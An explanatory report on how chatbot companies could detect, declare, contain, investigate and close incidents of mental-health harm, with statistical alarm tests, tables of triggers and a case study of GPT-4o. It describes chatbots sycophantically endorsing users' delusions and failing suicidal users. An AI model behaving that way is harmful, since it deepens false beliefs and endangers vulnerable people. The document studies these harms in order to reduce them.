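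British banking rules have a similar idea, called an impact tolerance. The rules assume that disruption will happen and require a bank to decide in advance the most disruption to an important service it can tolerate, including how long it can last. A chatbot company might likewise decide that the share of users with signs of psychosis must not exceed 0.08% for two weeks in a row.

A bank can measure an outage to the minute, but a chatbot company has to estimate harm with uncertain classifiers. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose setting tolerances only after companies have common categories of harm and then continuous monitoring, since the figures published so far are one-off snapshots. Otherwise, each company will in effect set its own baseline, and the baselines won't be comparable.

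For a service as large as ChatGPT, even a 1% rise would stand out from chance, so the company mainly has to decide which real changes are large enough to matter. A companion app with 50,000 users would expect only about 35 such people, so it could not distinguish a 20% rise from chance.

### When the usual level is already too high

The main objection to tolerances is that they can make a high level of harm look acceptable because it is not getting worse. Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that standing harms need "acceptable baselines". If OpenAI had adopted its October 2025 estimates as its baseline, any harm that ChatGPT was already doing would have counted as normal.

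A baseline can also drift upwards. Suppose a company tolerates a 5% rise and recalculates its baseline every quarter. If harm grows by 3% a quarter, each rise stays within the tolerance, but after four years the harm is 60% higher.

Trend measures have the same weakness. Mengesha and colleagues sort AI harms into four trajectories, according to whether exposure is growing and whether each exposure is becoming more harmful. They classed chatbots and self-harm as "Mitigating", even though they estimated that the number of harmful or inadequate conversations was rising. They warn that the label does not indicate the scale of harm, and that a "Receding" harm may still be a substantial burden. Their method also compares only two periods, so it would miss a sharp rise that reversed between them.

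A company could respond by adding an absolute ceiling, a level above which an incident stays open whatever the trend. The ceiling should probably apply to the chatbot's replies and not to the number of unwell users, because many of those users would be unwell without the chatbot. For example, the company could promise to keep an incident open while its chatbot endorses a clear delusion in more than one in 1,000 of the conversations where a user expresses one. It could also agree to lower its baseline whenever the rate falls and never to raise it without publishing a reason.

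A company setting its own ceiling would be tempted to choose one it already meets, so an outside body should set the ceiling or at least approve it. The number is as much a moral choice as a technical one. Gomez and colleagues concede this about their own thresholds, which they say favour harms that are easy to count over diffuse ones. Still, whoever sets a ceiling has to defend a particular level of harm, which nobody has to do when the threshold is a tolerance for change.

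### What reports from users can show

Classifiers analyze only the conversation, but relatives, doctors and users who have recovered can report what happened outside it. Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has led several studies of how to turn such reports into a warning system.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting people affected by an AI system, including users' relatives, report problems to a body that combines the reports and acts on patterns in them. In its speculative example, OpenAI collects transcripts and notes about ChatGPT, and a pattern of dangerous sycophancy leads to a rollback and a review of the company's internal tests. OpenAI did roll back its April 2025 update without such a system, but only because the fault was widespread and easy to joke about online. Dai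 and colleagues point out that a fault affecting a small group of users might never attract that attention.

Their approach is modeled on vaccine safety monitoring. In the United States, patients can report suspected side effects to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, and manufacturers and health workers must report some of them.

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) worked out how soon such reports could justify an alarm. Their test looks for groups that make up a larger share of the reports than of the people exposed. They ran it on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Young men were already known to be at higher risk, and the researchers wanted to see how early the test would have found this. One version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged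 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The result is impressive, but the researchers had the advantage of knowing which side effect to look for.

The test is sequential, which means that staff can check it after every report while the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays limited. With an ordinary statistical test, someone who checks every week will eventually get a false alarm by chance.

### A test for a doubled rate

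The same principle can show whether reports are arriving faster than usual. Suppose a company normally receives two reports a week that its chatbot has encouraged a delusion, and wants to know quickly if the rate doubles. It keeps a running measure of how much better a doubled rate explains the reports than the normal rate does. If λ is the expected number of reports a week, then after n reports in t weeks:

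evidence = 2^n × exp(−λt)

The evidence score starts at 1. Each report doubles it, and each week that passes divides it by exp(λ), which is about 7.4 when the expected rate λ is two reports a week. The alarm sounds if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is still two a week and reports arrive independently, the chance of this ever happening is at most one in 20, or 5%. A company that wanted to limit the chance to 1% would set the alarm at 100. Dai and colleagues use the same relationship between the threshold and the chance of a false alarm.

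| Weeks | Two reports a week (normal) | Four a week (doubled) | Five a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 10 | 81 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 22 | 352 |

At five reports a week, the evidence is just below the threshold after two weeks and far above it after three. If the rate exactly doubles, the alarm triggers after four weeks. A smaller rise may never trigger it, because the evidence tends to shrink when reports average fewer than about 2.9 a week.

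A long quiet period makes the test slower to detect a later rise in reports. After ten normal weeks, the evidence would have fallen to about 0.002, and a jump to five reports a week would then take seven weeks to set off the alarm. A company can avoid this delay by restarting the test whenever it releases a model, an option included in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026). But each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the company would have to raise the threshold to keep the overall risk at 5%.

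The probability that the rate has doubled after an alarm at 20 depends on how likely a doubling was beforehand, so the alarm does not make a doubling 95% certain. Suppose the company thinks that only about one release in 51 doubles the rate, which means odds of one to 50. Evidence of 20 raises the odds to 20 to 50, a probability of about 29%. That may still be enough to justify a declaration. If missing a real problem is 20 times as bad as declaring a false one, the company should declare whenever the probability exceeds about 5%.

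### False alarms after a lawsuit

The 5% limit covers only false alarms that arise by chance, not those that arise because people become more willing to report. Suppose a family sues the company, the case is on the evening news, and ten reports arrive the following week. Two describe new harm, which is the usual weekly number, and eight describe harm from the previous year that the families had not connected to a chatbot. If the company had just restarted the test, the evidence would reach about 139 that week, although the chatbot is no more dangerous than before.

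Although the alarm falsely indicates that harm is increasing, the eight old cases may be real. They suggest that the normal figure of two a week was too low all along. The company may need to declare an incident because of what the reports describe, but it shouldn't conclude that its latest model caused the harm. Asking when the harm began and counting cases by that date would prevent most of the confusion, but it would also slow the test because people take time to notice recent harm.

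Comparing groups of users is another defence. Suppose 20% of users have a new model but submit 50% of the reports, or 2.5 times their share. News coverage that makes everyone more likely to report would leave those percentages roughly the same. Dai and colleagues show how to allow for some difference in how readily groups report harm. If the new model's users are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average user to report a given harm, their true risk is at least twice the average (2.5 ÷ 1.25). The method works less well if the lawsuit names the new model, because its users may then be far more likely to report.

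Reports also tend to arrive in clusters. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that monthly counts of AI Incident Database entries on self-driving cars and deepfakes varied 12 to 14 times more than they would if incidents occurred independently. The doubled-rate test assumes independence, so with data like these its false alarm rate would be far above 5%.

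Public posts can provide an earlier but less specific signal. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy and feeling attached to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. A sequential test would have raised an alarm about the rise in therapy posts on 29 October 2024, around five months before OpenAI's leaders received the strange emails.

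That alarm would have been about use rather than harm, since many of the posts were grateful. Reddit users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the general public. The result also depended heavily on the choice of category, because the test never raised an alarm with a version of the therapy category learned from posts up to March 2023. The result is a good reason for a company to start investigating, but it is not enough to justify declaring an incident.

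### Declaration by experts

Abraham and colleagues doubt that any automatic count can determine when to declare an incident. They prefer to have experts declare which phase a type of harm has reached, as public-health agencies did during the Covid-19 pandemic when case counts were incomplete.

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, though some may exist |
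| Rare occurrence | Cases appear now and then |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use of the system |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Cases settle at a high level and nothing has reduced them |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but less often and less severely |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls work and cases are few |

Each phase suggests a different response, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits.

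Their study of self-driving cars supports their doubts about automatic counts. California requires companies to report every collision, so the researchers could compare the official record with the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports. When they applied the same phase rules to both, the results matched in only 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. A company or regulator relying on news reports alone would have learned very little about the true phase.

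Deepfakes show how a harm can become endemic without a spike. One study adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, and found that the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the study. The risk never crossed the study's threshold for an outbreak, so an alarm set to detect outbreaks would have missed the change. A limit on sudden increases in chatbot harm could fail in the same way. The adjustment is rough because it measures availability by how many people had bookmarked the software on a code-sharing site.

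Experts can read the cases to tell a real increase from a burst of publicity, a distinction the doubled-rate test cannot make. But their judgement has no known error rate and can be hard to check. For example, the full set of rules classed deepfakes as "endemic, mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention was working. Their reasoning is sound, but an industry panel might have preferred the original label.

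Experts on chatbot harm would probably disagree about the same point. They could reasonably describe mid-2025 as a time of rapid expansion. Since then, newer models have responded much better in tests, but the number of users has kept growing, so one expert might call the harm mitigated and another might not. A phase also describes a type of harm across the industry. It could help a regulator decide where to focus, but a company that waited for a panel to agree would be slow to investigate its own product.

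### Five candidate triggers

No single threshold covers delusion, dependence and suicidal crisis. The table compares five triggers that a company could adopt together. The last column shows whether each trigger is a published proposal or a "synthesis", meaning an idea that combines evidence from several sources.

| Trigger | Data source | Speed | False alarms | Blind spots | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
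| One grave case with a transcript | Users, families, lawyers | Days once it arrives, but often months after the harm began | Harm with another cause | People who never report | Synthesis |
| A cluster sharing a model version | Case files, support messages | Weeks | Many, unless the chatbot's behaviour also matches | Harm spread across versions or companies | Published (Gomez and colleagues) |
| A rise above tolerance | Classifier counts, user reports | Days to weeks | Publicity, new detectors, new users | High but steady harm, very slow rises | Published (Gomez and colleagues); the doubled-rate test and the ceiling are synthesis |
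| A failed long-conversation test | Simulated or replayed chats | Possibly before release | Failures that real users seldom meet | Situations that nobody thought to test | Synthesis |
| An outside clinical alert | Hospitals, clinics, crisis lines | Months | Doctors asking about chatbots more often | Patients who never seek care or mention a chatbot | Synthesis |

The first trigger should require both serious harm and a credible link to the chatbot's replies. Checking for both takes longer than acting on every alarming email, but the company can ask for the transcript on the day the email arrives. This is the only one of the five triggers that can work with a single victim, which matters when the harm is rare or the company is small.

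A failed test is the only trigger that can apply before anyone is harmed. Suitable tests exist, including DelusionEval and *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026). The company has to set the passing score before it sees the results, or a team under pressure to release will find reasons to accept a poor result. If a model fails before release, the company can delay it. If the model is already in use, a failure should be enough for a declaration even without a known victim, because users may be at risk now.

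Clinical alerts are slow because each hospital sees few cases, as at Vanderbilt. A workable rule might be to declare an incident when two unrelated clinicians describe the same pattern with the same chatbot within three months. Clinicians would have to ask patients about chatbots and know where to send a report.

The triggers are more useful together because they go wrong for different reasons. A lawsuit can inflate the number of user reports, but it doesn't change a model's score on a fixed test. A company could therefore declare a low-severity incident on any one trigger and raise the severity if a second, independent one follows. Several low-severity declarations a year that uncover no problem would be acceptable, as long as each takes little work to close.

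The simplest triggers would probably have worked first at OpenAI in 2025. The company could not have used a tolerance that spring because it was not yet counting users in distress. But a required sycophancy test might have stopped the April update, and Allan Brooks's email to support could have counted as a grave case with a transcript.

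## What should follow a declaration

Suppose a company reviews its closed cases together and finds that one version of its chatbot endorsed five users' delusions of persecution within a month. It declares an incident and names an owner. The owner should take the same steps as after a security breach, which are to save the evidence, stop the damage, tell affected customers, find the cause and close the case. But some of these steps can hurt the people the company is trying to protect.

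### The first day

The owner should first find out whether any of the five users is in danger. Trained reviewers can read each person's latest messages that day, looking for talk of suicide, threats to others or signs that the person has stopped sleeping. For suicidal users, OpenAI's target of reviewing trusted-contact alerts in under an hour is a reasonable standard. Those alerts don't cover users who are deluded but not suicidal, so the best help for them may come from a relative who has already written to the company. Staff can tell the relative how to find urgent care without revealing what the user wrote.

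Meanwhile, someone has to stop the routine deletion of evidence. Besides the transcripts, an investigator needs the user's stored memories, the system prompt, a record of which model wrote each reply, and a working copy of the model version used.

GPT-4o shows how easily that last item can be lost. OpenAI updated the model several times without changing its name. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that outside developers could reach the later versions only through a label that always pointed to the newest one. OpenAI removed that label in February 2026, and the most recent fixed copy it offers dates from November 2024. OpenAI may well keep others privately, but outside researchers cannot rerun the version that Allan Brooks talked to in May 2025.

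Keeping everything would seriously intrude on privacy. A narrower hold could cover the five accounts and, for comparison, a random sample of other conversations with the same version of the chatbot. Few people should have access, and the hold should have an end date.

### Limiting the suspected cause

The company then has to limit the harm before it knows exactly what is wrong. It has four main options.

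| Option | Speed | What it limits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | Hours to days | Every conversation with the suspect version | The earlier version may share the fault |
| Routing sensitive chats to another model | Immediate, once built | Chats that the detector recognises | Misses slow change, and can switch models mid-conversation |
| Limits on memory or session length | Days | Build-up over long or repeated chats | Breaks continuity that users rely on |
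| Gradual withdrawal | Weeks or months | Attachment to one model | Harmful replies continue in the meantime |

OpenAI has tried versions of all but the third on GPT-4o. The April 2025 rollback took about a day and restored a version that was also too flattering. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Protests began within hours, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

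*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from those days with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning. Lai also describes earlier research on users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, who spoke of deletion, departure and death.

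These posts are good evidence that removing a model can cause grief, but not of how common or lasting that grief is. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people who felt relieved had little reason to post. In the experiment described earlier, people who stopped using AI became less lonely on average. Withdrawing a model could therefore help most users and still badly hurt a few.

In late September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Routing is more precise than a rollback because people who use the model for recipes or code keep it. But it depends on a detector, which probably wouldn't have flagged the woman with the noisy neighbour until very late. Routing was also unpopular. In Wu's study of 61,846 #keep4o posts up to March 2026, about 21% of the posts that made a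 specific demand opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, such as routing and safety mechanisms. This percentage is approximate because a language model sorted the posts and Wu has not finished checking its accuracy.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, explaining that better replacements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is about 900,000 people if the percentage refers to the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported that month. The announcement did not mention harm, but the automated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) presents the retirement as a response to lawsuits.

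Two weeks' notice of the model's retirement did not prevent distress. Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement. The movement had already had six months to organise, so the peak does not show that notice is useless. About 12% of the posts with a specific demand asked for a fairer transition, such as more time or a better replacement.

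Withdrawing a model can also push users elsewhere. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available to developers. Some of the most attached users may therefore have moved to versions without ChatGPT's safeguards, where OpenAI would find it harder to see signs of distress.

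The evidence on limiting memory and session length is thinner. Many of the harmed users whom Moore and colleagues studied had hundreds of fairly short conversations, so a cap on session length might have done little for them. Clearing the chatbot's memory of a false belief seems more promising. But a company that erased everything would lose the history that tools such as OpenAI's safety summaries depend on. It could instead remove the belief from ordinary memory and keep a separate safety note.

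The response should depend on the harm. If a model is endorsing delusions or failing suicidal users, the company should roll it back or route the dangerous conversations to another model that day, even though this will upset some people. If the main harm is dependence, sudden removal is hard to justify. The company could stop offering the model to new users and give existing ones several months, a way to save their chats and a person to contact.

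### What the attorneys general asked for

Many of these steps appear in a letter that 42 state and territorial attorneys general sent on 9 December 2025 to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several makers of companion chatbots. The attorneys general set out 16 safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026 (Attorneys General, 2025).

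The letter's incident procedures closely resemble those that security teams use, although it does not mention cyberattacks. Companies would log incidents and fixes publicly, publish their response times and notify exposed users. A company that could not stop dangerous outputs would recall the chatbot, using procedures that have worked for other products.

Georgetown University's technology law institute had published a similar list five weeks earlier, written by three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies. The two lists share some wording, but Georgetown Law (2025) adds detailed questions for companies to answer.

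| Subject | Attorneys general | Georgetown Law |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | If the company cannot stem dangerous outputs | The same, with questions about past thresholds and the time from detection to recall |
| Notices to exposed users | Prompt, clear and direct | Direct, with specific examples |
| Response times | Published, for example 24 hours for high-risk outputs | The same, with the share of complaints resolved in 24, 48 and 72 hours |
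| Responsibility | Named executives | Named executives, and a public record of who authorised each release |
| Memory and session length | Not covered | Experiments on how they affect sycophancy, with published results |
| Alerts to police, parents or clinicians | A published protocol | Not covered |

A 24-hour target makes sense for a single dangerous reply, but with cumulative harm it is unclear when the 24 hours begin. A company could appear fast by declaring late, so it should publish both the time from the first known signal to the declaration and the time from the declaration to containment. The answer to Georgetown's question about the time from detection to recall would show some of the same delay.

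Neither list sets a threshold for a recall. Recalling a chatbot is easier than recalling a car in one respect, because the company can replace the model for all its users at once. But the replacement may not reach copies that other businesses run, and it does not undo beliefs that users have already formed.

Nor does either list ask companies to preserve transcripts, which an investigator would need to find out what went wrong.

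OpenAI initially said it was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns, while Microsoft declined to comment, according to California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. No company appears to have published a formal reply. The letter had no legal force, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* noted that it documents a warning, which could make a later lawsuit more persuasive.

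Lawsuits followed. Florida, which had signed the letter, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, seeking civil penalties and limits on collecting children's data, among other changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Bernama (2026) reported that later that month 42 attorneys general, not necessarily those who signed the letter, subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. OpenAI told Bloomberg Government that it was cooperating. Five of the eight states that sued in October are listed as signatories in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*.

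OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its existing protections for children and calling for policies that cover the whole industry. Meta had agreed to new child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement that August, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A similar settlement could make some of the letter's requests binding, but only on the company that signed it.

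### Notices to exposed users

After a data breach, a company can often list the people whose records the attacker copied, but it is much harder to identify who was exposed to a sycophantic chatbot. The attorneys general define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, including outputs that make the chatbot seem human. Nearly every regular user has probably seen one, and if everyone gets a notice, most people will ignore it.

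A stricter definition still covers many people. Over four weeks, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 2.1 million with severe potential to distort beliefs, at the rate Sharma and colleagues found. The company could require repeated endorsement of the same belief across several conversations, but false alarms would remain.

A notice could also do harm. A user who thinks someone is watching them would learn that the company has been examining their chats. The attorneys general quote one chatbot as writing, "They are killing me, it hurts". A user who received that message might read a notice about the model's withdrawal as proof that it was true. Someone who depends on the chatbot might feel ashamed, or afraid of losing it. About 13% of the #keep4o posts with a specific demand objected to stigma, such as descriptions of users as addicted or delusional.

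There is still a good case for telling people. Someone who holds a false belief because a chatbot endorsed it may have no other way to learn that the chatbot was unreliable. They may be about to leave a job or a marriage because of that belief. Allan Brooks recovered after a second chatbot contradicted the first, so outside information can help at least some people.

Georgetown's version seems riskier than the letter's. Georgetown recommends a "Flo notice", named after a period-tracking app that had to tell users, under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, that it had shared their health data. The notice would include specific examples of the harmful outputs. These make sense for a healthy user who wants to know what went wrong, but they could repeat a deluded user's delusion in an official message.

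Nobody seems to have tested such notices on people with delusions or strong attachments. The closest guide is a sample reply that OpenAI published alongside its work with clinicians, for a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, gently states that no aircraft can do this, avoids calling the user crazy and suggests talking to a doctor, friend or relative. A notice could follow the same approach but would need to be much shorter, because the reader cannot ask it questions. It might read:

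> In March, our chatbot sometimes agreed with people too readily, even about things that were not true. We have since changed it. If it influenced an important decision, you may want to talk that over with someone you trust. You can also speak to a member of our staff.

This wording is a synthesis and would need clinical review. It blames the product rather than the reader, and it quotes nothing from anyone's chats. The company could send it to everyone who used the affected version, so receiving it would not mark anyone as unwell. Clinically trained staff could then contact the few people whose cases they had reviewed, starting with those who had written in.

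The company should also test the notice on a small scale. It could send it to 100,000 randomly chosen users, then to another 100,000 two weeks later. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 150 people in each group would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. A trial of that size would probably detect a rise of a third (50 people) but not a rise of a tenth (15 people). People who have recovered from delusions could help with the wording before the trial.

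Reports to authorities carry less risk of this kind because trained officials read them. The company should send a first report on reasonable suspicion, without waiting for the notice to be ready, and correct it later.

### Finding the cause

The investigation should start by replaying the five conversations. Because a chatbot's replies vary, the team gives the suspect version the same history several times and counts how often it endorses the belief. The team then repeats the test on the previous version, and on the suspect version with memory switched off. Suppose the suspect version endorses the belief in 40 of 100 replays, the previous version in 12, and the suspect version without memory in 15. Memory, or the way the suspect version uses it, would then probably be a large part of the problem.

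The company chose the five conversations because they had gone badly, so they are not a representative sample. To find out how often the fault appears in ordinary use, the team also needs the random sample it preserved on the first day.

Replays can't show what happened offline, so a clinician should lead interviews with users who are well enough, and with users' relatives, about sleep, medication, drugs and other stresses. Users should be free to refuse.

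### Who should be able to declare

These steps happen only if someone is willing to declare an incident. The product team usually knows the chatbot best and can change it fastest, but it may have targets for daily users, and a declaration can lead to the withdrawal of a popular feature. At OpenAI, good user numbers outweighed testers' doubts about the April 2025 update. A company that can declare a "Code Orange" in response to competition can also declare a safety incident, but the product team should not be the only one with the power to do so.

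Safety staff have less reason to wait. The attorneys general want companies to separate revenue from safety decisions, and Georgetown Law adds that executives' pay should not reward sycophantic design. Separating the two is not enough if managers can overrule every warning. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October state suits allege that whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs gave OpenAI reason to know of its products' dangers, and that it did not effectively reduce them.

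A regulator doesn't depend on chatbot sales, but it can't see the conversations unless the company hands them over. The subpoena to OpenAI came six months after the attorneys general wrote their letter. An outside panel could include psychiatrists and former users, though it would probably meet too rarely to make the first decision. OpenAI already consults nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, but Georgetown Law questions how independent they are and whether they can change a decision that affects revenue.

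A reasonable division of these powers, again a synthesis, would let any senior member of the safety staff declare a low-severity incident alone. The product team could also declare one but could not veto or close one. Lawyers could advise on wording and reporting duties but would not decide whether an incident exists. An executive who refused to raise the severity would have to write down why, and the outside panel would read those explanations every quarter. A regulator could order a declaration if it learned of a pattern the company had missed.

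Safety staff might declare incidents too often, or use declarations to win arguments with the product team. This risk is tolerable as long as a low-severity declaration only preserves evidence and starts an inquiry. Withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people should need a second signature, except when lives are in immediate danger.

### When to close

Some ChatGPT users will always show signs of psychosis or mania, so OpenAI has to be able to end an incident while permanently monitoring the underlying problem and keeping someone responsible for it. The criteria below are a synthesis, and their numbers are examples.

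| Question | Condition for closing |
|---|---|
| Are the known users safe? | Staff have followed up every case and left each person a way to get back in touch |
| Does the company know the cause? | Tests support an explanation, and the fix is in use |
| Has the chatbot improved? | It endorses a clear delusion in fewer than one in 1,000 relevant conversations for eight weeks |
| Are users as a whole worse off? | Signs of psychosis are no more common than in a comparison group, including among teenagers |
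| Do the right people know? | The company has informed users and authorities of its findings |
| Who agrees? | The outside panel has approved the closure and a rule for reopening |

The third condition requires a large sample. If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations in which a user expresses a delusion, the company can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. A chatbot that failed exactly that often would have a 5% chance of passing. If reviewers find two failures, they need about 6,300 conversations for the same confidence. A small companion app may never have that many and would have to rely more on simulated ones.

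The company should use the same detector throughout the incident, so that nobody mistakes a change in definition for an improvement. Withdrawing the model isn't enough to close an incident. GPT-4o's harmful replies in ChatGPT stopped on 13 February 2026, but anyone the model had already misled may still have held a false belief the next day.

Sometimes the team will not find a cause. If the chatbot's replies meet the standard and no new cases appear for six months, the panel could allow the company to close the incident as unexplained. The company should keep the preserved evidence for a further fixed period, because some users will take longer than six months to recognise what happened to them.
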